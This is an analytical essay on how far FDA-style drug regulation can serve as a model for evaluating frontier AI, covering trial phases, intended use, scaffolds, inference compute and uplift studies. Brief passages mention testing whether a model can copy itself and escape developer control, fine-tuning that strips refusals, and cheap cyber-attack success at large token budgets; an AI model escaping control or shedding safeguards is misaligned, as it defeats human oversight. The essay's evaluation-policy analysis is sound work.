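# Limits of the regulatory science analogy for frontier AI evaluation

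## What regulatory science does and why it is applied to AI

Regulatory science is the body of tests, standards and statistics that government agencies use to judge whether a drug, medical device or chemical is safe enough to sell. People associate the term mainly with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose *Focus Areas of Regulatory Science* defines it as "the science of developing new tools, standards, and approaches" for judging the "safety, efficacy, quality, and performance" of products the agency oversees. It produces laboratory assays, animal models, methods of data analysis, written guidance, and reference materials for checking that a test measures correctly. For about a decade, lawyers, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed judging AI in a similar way.

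### One drug, from animal tests to the pharmacy

A company developing a new drug begins with preclinical studies. These are usually small, but the rules in the FDA's *Step 2* require them to give detailed information on dosing and toxicity. The rules also set minimum standards for staff, equipment, written protocols and quality checks, which give a reviewer who was never in the laboratory some reason to trust the results. The company uses these studies to decide whether to test the drug in people and roughly what dose to start with.

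The company then sends the agency its animal data, manufacturing information and study plans. Reviewers have 30 days to let human trials begin or put them on hold, though holds are rare. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to this stage, gives the size of each trial phase and the odds of passing it.

Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers learn how much of the drug the body tolerates and which side effects appear quickly. About 70% of drugs advance to Phase 2, which tests the drug in up to several hundred patients for a few months to two years. Phase 2 adds safety data and helps researchers design the next phase, but it is too small to show that the drug works. Only about a third of drugs advance to Phase 3, which enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. Its results matter most in the final decision, because it can show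 a benefit in a defined group of patients and because trials of this size are more likely to reveal rare or slow side effects. Some 25 to 30% of drugs pass Phase 3. At these rates, the three phases stop all but six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials.

A trial's end point is the outcome that counts as success, and the agency and the company agree on it as part of designing the trial. Ideally it is something patients care about, such as survival, but often it is a surrogate, a stand-in that researchers can measure sooner, such as tumour size. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that in some areas of medicine most or all new drugs now reach the market on the basis of surrogate end points.

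If the results are good enough, the company applies to sell the drug. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review, and a team then reviews all the data. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the application has to show that the drug is safe and effective for "its intended use in the population studied". A general-purpose AI model has no obvious counterpart to that intended use or population.

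How much evidence a drug needs for approval is a policy choice. From the 1960s, the FDA's standard was two large controlled trials. In February 2026, two of its top officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one would normally be enough. The law had allowed a single trial with supporting evidence since 1997, and many recent drugs had already reached the market that way, as BioPharma Dive reported.

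The FDA continues to monitor drugs after approval because, as its *Step 5* acknowledges, complete safety information is impossible at that point. The agency collects reports of harm and can add warnings to a drug's label, take the drug off the market, or ask for further studies, though it does not always get them. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to follow-up research five years later, according to a count cited by Carpenter and Ezell.

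### The veto and the tests behind it

Someone who asks for "an FDA for AI" may want an institution, meaning a regulator that can keep a product off the market, or a science, meaning tests good enough that refusing approval based on them is reasonable.

In drug regulation, the firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell call this combination approval regulation. Testing and approval strengthen each other. The regulator probably sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. The regulator also takes an interest in how the firm ran the tests, because it needs the results for its own decision.

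Methods for testing a product and the legal power to block its sale can exist separately, and historically they did. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the US government inspect and remove drugs already on sale, but gave it no general power to block them beforehand. Congress added a safety review before sale in 1938, after a poisonous elixir of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The methods behind these reviews came partly from outside the FDA. Pharmacologists and statisticians developed many of them, and cancer researchers at the National Cancer Institute did much to shape the FDA's idea of testing in phases. AI policy has already had testing without a veto. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, made some developers report test results to the government but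 gave no official the power to block a release based on those results.

Congress could create a veto over AI models with one statute, but it could not legislate a test that predicts what a model will do once millions of people have it. The harder question for the analogy is whether AI evaluation has such tests or could get them, and advocates and critics of an AI agency tend to overlook it.

### What testers measure in an AI model

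Most of these proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, explain chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, and many of the abilities that make it useful to honest users would also help criminals. Developers and government institutes therefore run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do and, in this context, mostly whether it can do something dangerous. For example, a tester might give the model a computer system with a known flaw and record whether it breaks in. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave US senators another example in 2023: checking whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reprints his testimony.

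The result depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. A model that fails on the first attempt may succeed with a better prompt, software tools, a little extra training or a hundred more attempts. The effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The closest equivalent in toxicology is probably raising the dose until an effect appears, though the similarity is limited.

Toxicologists also distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, while risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Bleach under the sink is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on whether a toddler lives in the house. A model's skill at exploiting software flaws is a hazard too. The risk depends on who can use the model, which requests the developer blocks and how fast defenders repair their systems.

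Capability evaluations mostly measure hazard, whereas a drug reviewer must also estimate the risk to patients and weigh it against the benefit. A capability evaluation is more like a surrogate end point than a count of injured patients, because it records something expected to come before harm. Researchers trust a surrogate when they have seen it change along with the outcome that matters, but there are few cases of catastrophic AI misuse to compare evaluations with. There is also little evidence about benefits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, examines only vulnerabilities and leaves companies to choose their own measures.

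### A proposal that keeps coming back

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2016, but the idea gained prominence after a Senate hearing in May 2023. There, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an agency that would license AI projects above a certain scale and set specific tests that models must pass before release. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, called for a safety review like the FDA's. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) counted 43 submissions that mentioned the FDA as an inspiration when the US government invited comments on AI accountability that year.

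In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that companies should have to prove their models safe "just like an FDA drug". The executive order President Trump signed on June 2 was quite different. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he had been due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it.

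The result was Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. This period comes before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it, although news reports described the scheme as a review before release. Under a final clause, none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

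The order creates no veto, evidently by design. The testing also differs from drug testing in ways that have drawn less comment. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. They are classified, so outside scientists cannot check them as they might check a published assay, although the agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers. The threshold determines which models the scheme covers, and the order sets no score at which a model fails. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency to make the determination, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

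The debate continued after the order. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI.

### What approval regulation needs in order to work

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell list six conditions that such a regime depends on and that drug regulation broadly meets. They ask how far frontier AI met these conditions in 2024.

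| Condition | In drug regulation | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule, in a category that the law defines | Further training or new surrounding software can change a model's risk, so it is unclear what counts as a new product |
| Identifiable firms | High costs and patents make the companies easy to find | The main developers are well known, but other firms deploy and alter their models |
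| Ways to find and measure risk | Reviewers know most of the harms to look for and have probability models for them | Some harms may have no calculable probability, and nobody has yet imagined others |
| Observable testing | Drugs under study need the agency's clearance, and hospitals, funders and statisticians see the trials too | Developers hesitate to share information, and their documentation is patchy |
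| Observable development | Insurers and licensed prescribers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug unnoticed | A laboratory could build a model quietly, though its computing provider might notice a large training run |
| A supportive industry and professions | A manageable number of firms, and doctors with standards of their own | Rising costs favour a few large firms, cheaper methods could favour many small ones, and professional standards are young |

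The third condition matters most. Liver damage is a common concern with new drugs because many of them pass through the liver. Doctors can define it, detect it and say how often it leads to a transplant or death. It also tends to occur often enough in trials for ordinary large-sample statistics to apply. Carpenter and Ezell name two main obstacles for AI. The first is enforcing the rules on testing and release. The second, which they call "perhaps most important", is that AI evaluation does not fit methods that rely on large samples and well-defined risks, because no one has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

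They accept that better policy or changes in the industry could bring about the missing conditions, and they write of their comparison that "nothing in this section should be construed as an impossibility result". Critics who cite the paper as a refutation of the whole idea read too much into it.

### The case for the analogy

Defenders of the analogy can reply that drug regulation did not meet these conditions at the start either. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts on the FDA and on AI and examined how the agency regulates its riskiest category of medical devices. It concluded that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, are at least as complex as those devices and more novel. But the FDA has dealt with other new technologies, such as gene editing and medical software, without knowing in advance everything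 that could go wrong. When uncertainty is high, it can limit early experiments to a narrow scope. For a new medicine, it may start with a broad criterion, little more than that the product should not harm the body, and make its requirements more specific as the developer provides evidence.

According to the institute, this works because the developer bears the burden of proof. A company has a reason to explain its product if it cannot sell it until it has convinced the regulator. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the interviewers that "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology". The institute recommended that foundation models pass an approval gate before they reach the market, but accepted that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts and that its methods may miss systemic risks and unexpected capabilities.

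Drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, the AI Now Institute argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. In this account, mandatory testing produced that knowledge, which improved later testing. If so, the immaturity of AI evaluation is a reason to require testing now rather than wait for the science to mature. But the institute doubts that FDA-style review suits foundation models. It thinks such review fits best for particular applications, where a regulator can ask whether a product works for a stated purpose, and it calls identifying all the possible harms of a base model in advance "potentially intractable". It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

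The history partly supports the claim that regulation speeds up the science, but the FDA borrowed heavily from researchers it did not control, and the whole development took most of a century. Carpenter and Ezell also worry about learning by experience, because the worst AI risks, if they materialise, may leave a situation that is hard to escape. The sulfanilamide deaths led to a better law, but a regulator cannot count on every AI disaster being small enough to learn from.

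Regulation can bring about only some of the six conditions. A law can make companies register their models, report their tests and admit inspectors, and drug testing became observable largely through such requirements. Another condition, a stable product identity, depends on more than law. The law defines what counts as a new drug, but chemistry keeps the molecule the same from the first trial to the pharmacy shelf, and thousands of patients' experiences add up to evidence because they all took the same thing. A reporting duty would not make an AI model stable in this way.

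## A product with no fixed use and no fixed form

A drug reviewer has a stable molecule and a statement of its intended use, which names the condition, the patients and how they will take the drug. Much of the rest of the review depends on this statement.

A drug's intended use determines how it is tested. A company that wants to sell a drug for high blood pressure in adults recruits adults with that condition, measures their blood pressure and perhaps counts their strokes, and compares them with people on a placebo or an older drug. The intended use also determines how much harm is tolerable. A chemotherapy drug that destroys white blood cells may be worth taking for a lethal cancer, but no agency would approve it for headaches. American regulators approved even thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer, under a programme that strictly controls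 who takes it.

Device law separates uses in the same way. Under the U.S. Code, as Congress amended it in 2022, the FDA can ban a device for one intended use and leave it legal for others. Medical AI usually has an intended use too, and the choice of measure depends on it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 29 researchers. Participants noted that detecting cancer, ranking patients by urgency and summarising records each call for different measures. They also wanted developers to test such tools in the settings where hospitals will use them.

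### One score, three decisions

Suppose a general-purpose model answers 90% of the questions correctly on a long test of science and programming. Its developer wants to offer it as a coding assistant, a tutor for twelve-year-olds and an adviser to biologists.

A score of 90% may well be good enough for the coding assistant. Programmers run their code, so many mistakes show up within minutes and do little harm, although a subtle security flaw could survive. A twelve-year-old using the tutor, however, cannot tell which 10% of its answers are wrong. A tutor also needs to help children learn, which the test did not measure, so a reviewer would probably ask for a trial against ordinary lessons. The biology adviser's correct answers are themselves a concern, because knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher might also help someone trying to grow a pathogen. A higher score could therefore be a reason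 to restrict access.

The same 90% result could support releasing the model, running another study, or limiting who may use it, depending on the product. A drug regulator could make a separate decision for each of the three products. That is much harder with an AI model, because all three run on the same weights and a user can move from homework to virology in one conversation.

### Whether a test needs a use

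In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) use this difficulty to make a general argument against testing models apart from their uses. They start from older AI systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants. An evaluator knows what such a system should predict and what inputs it will receive, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. But developers train general-purpose models on a much broader objective, such as predicting the next word, which gives the evaluator no obvious target. Evaluators therefore test general abilities such as reasoning and hope that the results carry over to real tasks, a connection that Wang and colleagues call "often quite tenuous".

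Second, they argue that whether a wrong answer harms anyone depends on who reads it, what that person does next and what checks their employer has in place. These facts depend on the application as well as the model, so a test of the model alone "cannot adequately surface concrete harms". They apply this argument to California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. In their view, such an assessment may miss harms that depend on the application.

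The argument is convincing for harms that arise in a particular workplace, such as bad legal advice or unfair hiring, but weaker for catastrophic misuse. If a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, a regulator hardly needs to know whether the developer intended the model for tutoring. Chemical regulators already classify substances as corrosive or carcinogenic based on their intrinsic properties, regardless of how the buyer plans to use them.

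Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, if regulating uses is impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. Biological misuse could plausibly meet those conditions. Wang and colleagues remain wary because technical rules encourage evasion. For example, European rules on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, and seed producers turned to altering plants with chemicals or radiation, which may be no safer.

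A hazard test still requires assumptions about the user. Testers have to decide whether the attacker is a novice or a trained biologist, what equipment the attacker owns, and how long the attacker persists, and each choice can change the result. Finding a hazard also doesn't settle how much of it to accept, because that depends on the benefits, which depend on the uses. I therefore expect hazard tests to support a decision to investigate or add safeguards more easily than a decision that a model is safe enough.

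Defenders of the analogy can also point out that a drug's intended use does not strictly limit how it is prescribed. American doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, and they often do. If drug regulation can work despite this, perhaps AI regulation can work for a model whose users keep finding new uses for it.

But unapproved prescribing still relies heavily on the original approval. The doctor knows the drug's usual dose and common side effects from trials for another condition. The doctor is also licensed, examines the patient, and can be sued for a reckless choice. The law restricts the manufacturer's promotion of the unapproved use. Most AI users have no such intermediary, and a general-purpose model has no approved use to extrapolate from.

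A developer can create something closer to an intended use by limiting access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model with strong hacking abilities only to selected partners, to help them secure their software. Reviewers can sensibly assess the risks and benefits of such a release, but limiting access gives up much of a general-purpose model's commercial appeal.

### What exactly the testers tested

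Even a developer that stated one use would have trouble keeping the product the same. After a test, someone can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples), which may remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. They can also connect it to tools such as a web browser or a laboratory database, or change the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the same model's pass rate on a set of 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold.

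More computation at the time of use can have a similar effect. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) cite OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performs better on many tasks when given more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A law that identified dangerous models by the computation used to train them would probably have missed o1-mini.

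This is a problem for statistics as well as for legal definitions because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, regulators can pool results only from comparable products. If one laboratory measures a 20% pass rate for a model and another measures 80% for the same model in a different scaffold, the 50% average may not describe any system that people use. Similarly, an incident report about last month's version is evidence about this month's only if the developer did not change the relevant behaviour, and outsiders may not know whether it did.

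Some drugs change too. Manufacturers grow biological medicines in living cells, and a change in the process can alter the product. They then have to show that the new version is comparable to the old one, often with laboratory tests rather than new clinical trials. They can do this because they have a fair idea which properties of the molecule affect patients. AI developers could rerun a set of tests after every update, but they know much less about which results need to stay the same.

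### Review times and release dates

The FDA aims to decide on most applications for new molecules within ten months of accepting them for review, or six months for drugs with priority status. Counting the wait for acceptance, a standard review takes about a year. A voucher scheme the agency launched in 2025 aims for one to two months for a small number of drugs. Development takes far longer. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the idea, quotes the US National Academies' figure of 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration and contrasts it with AI models that "often come and go in just 10-15 months".

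Companies release new models even faster. Anthropic announced its restricted preview on April 7, 2026, and by June it had released two more frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In May, the most capable models on general sale included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies released successors within about six months.

Comparing the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months between AI releases exaggerates the mismatch. Most of a drug's years go into discovery and trials rather than the agency's review. The gap between two AI releases is also shorter than the time it takes to develop either model, since a company can work on several at once. Comparing the length of the review with the product's commercial life is more useful. A drug may sell for decades, so a one-year review is short by comparison. The same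 review could take up most of a model's commercial life, and by the time users had reported enough problems to learn from, many of them would have moved to its successor.

A faster regulator would help with the first problem. The 30 days of government access in the June executive order fit the release calendar reasonably well but are too short for anything like a Phase 3 trial.

### How far published tests trail the models

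Independent research already has trouble keeping up. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of academic publications from January 2022 to April 2026 and retrieved 112,303 records. They used a language model to sort the records, checked a sample themselves, and found 18,574 papers that tested named language models on tasks in medicine, law, education and other fields.

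One study compared the most capable model tested in each paper with the most capable one publicly available at the time of the test. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. In early 2026, the most common main model in new papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

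The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the test, so the audit assumed that the others ran their tests 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Changing the assumed delay from zero to a year lowered the overall median from 14.84 points to 3.83. The gaps measure capability and do not translate directly into months.

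The audit matters to the analogy because the FDA learned much of its science from outside researchers. An AI regulator that relied on the academic literature in the same way would often be reading about weaker systems than the one awaiting a decision, and might not know how the researchers had set them up. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, which would make it clearer what each paper tested, but the papers would still often cover older models. Because the audit covers academic papers, it does not show that developers' own hazard tests before release are out of date.

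### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have ways of handling products that change. Each year, the World Health Organization recommends influenza strains for the coming season's vaccines, and the FDA chooses the strains for the American market. Manufacturers can then update a licensed vaccine with the new strains without repeating the large trials that supported the original licence.

This works because the manufacturing process stays largely the same, and scientists understand how the vaccine provokes an immune response and have decades of experience with earlier versions. Protection still varies considerably from year to year, so the older evidence is a better guide to safety than to effectiveness. A new frontier model may also come from a familiar training process, but researchers cannot yet predict its abilities from that process with similar confidence. Manufacturers update the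 strain so that the vaccine keeps protecting against the same disease, whereas developers usually build a new model to do things its predecessor could not.

AI medical devices are a closer precedent. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer gets approval for future updates along with the device, and does not have to apply again for updates that follow the plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, the methods for developing and checking them, and an assessment of their effects. For instance, the maker of a program that examines photographs of skin might plan to retrain it on images from a new camera and state beforehand how accurate the new version must be.

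According to a JD Supra summary of the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for devices in general, the changes must keep the device within its intended use. Changes that require new clinical data or add a new group of patients are generally unsuitable. The U.S. Code also limits gradual drift. A company can seek clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one already on the market, but it must compare its device with the version of the older one that the FDA originally reviewed, not a version changed under a plan.

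Developers could probably use such plans for modest updates to an AI model. A company might commit in advance to retraining a model to refuse certain requests more reliably, rerunning a fixed set of hazard tests, and withdrawing the update if any score rose by more than a stated margin. I doubt a new frontier model would qualify, because its developer cannot list all the new abilities beforehand, and some may be discovered only after release. Without an intended use, the plan would also lack the limit that device makers use to judge whether a change has gone too far.

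### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating the company, so nobody would have to decide whether a fine-tuned model in a new scaffold was legally a new product. Their illustrative rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The developer would report at regular intervals on dangerous new abilities in any of its systems and how it had tested for them, and on major decisions between those dates.

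Ball and Ramakrishnan take banking as their model. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug already shipped to pharmacies does not usually become more dangerous because of something the company does later. An AI developer is more like the bank, since it keeps changing and operating its systems after release. Supervising the company would also cover risks that no test of a model can detect, such as poor security around valuable research secrets. It would also avoid giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, which they would have if legal duties began only when they found one.

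The main drawback is incomplete coverage. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a small company or a group using a freely available model could pose a serious risk while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" to this. Large developers might also split their spending between subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with that tactic, and it would be easy to spot among so few frontier companies.

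The proposal still depends on good tests, because a supervisor who receives a report of a new ability has to judge how large that ability is and whether it has grown since the last report.

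## No dose-response curve and no stable reference materials

A supervisor comparing such reports needs a scale that means the same thing every time. Toxicologists use the dose. They give groups of animals different amounts of a substance, record how often or how strongly an effect appears in each group, and fit a curve to the results. The standard curve is

E(d) = E0 + Emax·d^h / (EC50^h + d^h)

Here d is the dose and E(d) is the effect at that dose. E0 is the effect with no dose, such as the share of untreated rats that develop liver damage. Emax is the most the substance can add to that baseline, EC50 is the dose that produces half of Emax, and h sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose EC50 is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and h is 2. A dose of 3 mg/kg then produces about 8% of the maximum added effect, and 30 mg/kg produces 90%. A toxicologist who has fitted the curve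 can also estimate the effect of 15 mg/kg, about 69%, without dosing more animals.

To set a limit, regulators often start from the highest dose at which researchers observed no harm in animals. If that is 10 mg/kg a day, they might divide it by a safety factor of 100: ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. The limit is then 0.1 mg/kg a day, or 7 mg for a 70 kg adult. If people take in 0.02 mg/kg a day, they are five times below the limit and have a margin of safety of 500, which is the ratio of the dose that left the animals unharmed to the dose people take in.

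The method is rougher than the arithmetic suggests. The starting figure depends on which doses the researchers chose and how many animals they used, and repeat tests of the same chemical quite often put it in a different toxicity class. Species also respond differently. Thalidomide, for example, deforms rabbit embryos but rarely deforms rat embryos. For carcinogens that damage DNA, regulators usually assume that no dose is completely safe and extrapolate in a straight line down from the tumour rates seen at high doses. If 10 mg/kg a day causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals, they expect one extra case per million at 0.0001 mg/kg a day, which no feasible experiment could confirm.

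A milligram is the same amount in every laboratory and every year. AI evaluators have tried several quantities, but none is constant in this way.

### Candidates for a dose

Training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model, is a poor guide to ability, though lawmakers like it because the developer can count it before release. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, because better training methods had made the original threshold too high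 in less than a year. Training compute also doesn't measure how much of a product anyone receives, since it only describes how the company made it.

Task length is a better measure of ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a suite of cyber exercises, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI fits a logistic curve to the success rates, which on a logarithmic axis has the same equation as a dose-response curve. But task length measures how difficult a task is, which makes it a poor analogue for the dose of a drug.

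That leaves inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. Testers can increase it without changing the model, and an attacker can buy more of it.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI tested this directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with far larger inference compute budgets than usual. They also included AISI's existing results from two cyber benchmarks, which covered a partly different set of models. The combined results cover 12 models, with no more than ten on any one benchmark.

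The budgets for the five main benchmarks ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers. After each submission, it received feedback on whether the answer was right in half of the runs, and only an acknowledgement in the other half. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

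| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
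| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The spread of the two large gains was almost as wide as their averages, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way to identify the correct one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

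The gains are small partly because of the starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, but that gain is measured from 1 million tokens rather than from the top of the usual range.

Extra tokens helped most clearly in cyber tasks. On one of the two cyber benchmarks, a set of 71 exercises in which the model breaks into a system to find hidden text, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes earlier work with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the full budget cost about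 $10 on average, which even a poor attacker could afford.

The other cyber benchmark, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

How a model uses its token budget also affects its score. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total into ten shorter attempts, the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose by only three points, and three of the six models did worse. Toxicologists face a similar problem, since a week's supply of a medicine can be fatal if taken in one evening. They therefore fix a schedule as well as a dose, and McFadyen and colleagues similarly want evaluators to report how they allocated the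 tokens, along with scores over a range of budgets.

### Effort and exposure

These curves resemble dose-response curves, but they plot the number of test tasks the model solves against how much effort its user pays for. A toxicology curve plots injury against the dose the victim receives. The nearest AI equivalent of exposure would combine the number of people with access to a model, the share of them who want to do damage, and the number and defences of their targets. None of these appears in the AISI data, and the simulated company network had no active defenders.

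A regulator who tried to derive a limit anyway might divide 30 million tokens by 100 to get 300,000, but there is no reason to think that this cap would protect anyone. The factor of 100 in toxicology allows for differences between animals and people and among people, and nothing comparable separates a simulated network from a real one. Unlike a chemical company, a developer could enforce the cap on accounts it hosts, but users could open several accounts or download another model. The cap would also block much ordinary programming, for which evaluators routinely allow a million tokens or more.

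Any limit would soon be out of date anyway, because each new model has its own curve. Newer models in the study generally solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. On four of six benchmarks, they also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. But AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so the curve does not simply shift to the left.

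Even the estimated pace of progress depends on the token budget. When the budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time rises from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year becomes about 60% steeper. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to an earlier AISI post, so the 14-hour figure appears to lie beyond the data, where a fitted curve is least reliable.

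A regulator can still use a capability curve to estimate what an attacker with $10 or $1,000 could achieve on the tested tasks, but not how much damage would follow.

### From a score to a harm

Drug regulators face a similar gap with surrogate end points. Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke because large trials of several kinds of drug found that lowering it reduced strokes. Other surrogates have failed the same check. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to patients recovering from heart attacks, reasonably assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

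Many surrogate endpoints in use today have weaker support than blood pressure, so drug trials and AI evaluations differ partly in degree. But drug researchers can check a surrogate later by counting deaths. For AI, cyber crime is probably the best area to try something similar, because attacks are frequent. Researchers could compare models' scores with how quickly criminals exploit newly published flaws, although victims seldom learn which model, if any, an attacker used. There have been almost no attacks with engineered pathogens, so researchers have little data for a similar comparison there.

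Human uplift studies try to close part of the gap by measuring how much better people perform a task with a model than without one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends three groups: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, people with those tools and the model, and the model alone. The third group shows whether people contribute anything beyond passing on the model's answer.

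Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure is a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is performance with the model and H is performance without it. If 8 of 100 volunteers succeed unaided and 40 of 100 succeed with the model, U is 5. But U is also 5 if success rises from 1 in 10,000 people to 5 in 10,000, and a regulator would view the two results very differently. If nobody succeeds unaided, U becomes infinite, which they treat as a flag for a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, this could easily happen by chance. With 20 unaided volunteers and a true success rate of 5%, there is about a 36% chance that none succeeds.

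Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to choose a harmless task that resembles making one. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on such a task predicts performance on similar ones, and suggest a minimum R² of 0.25 on new data. That would still leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. They also find small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare in existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

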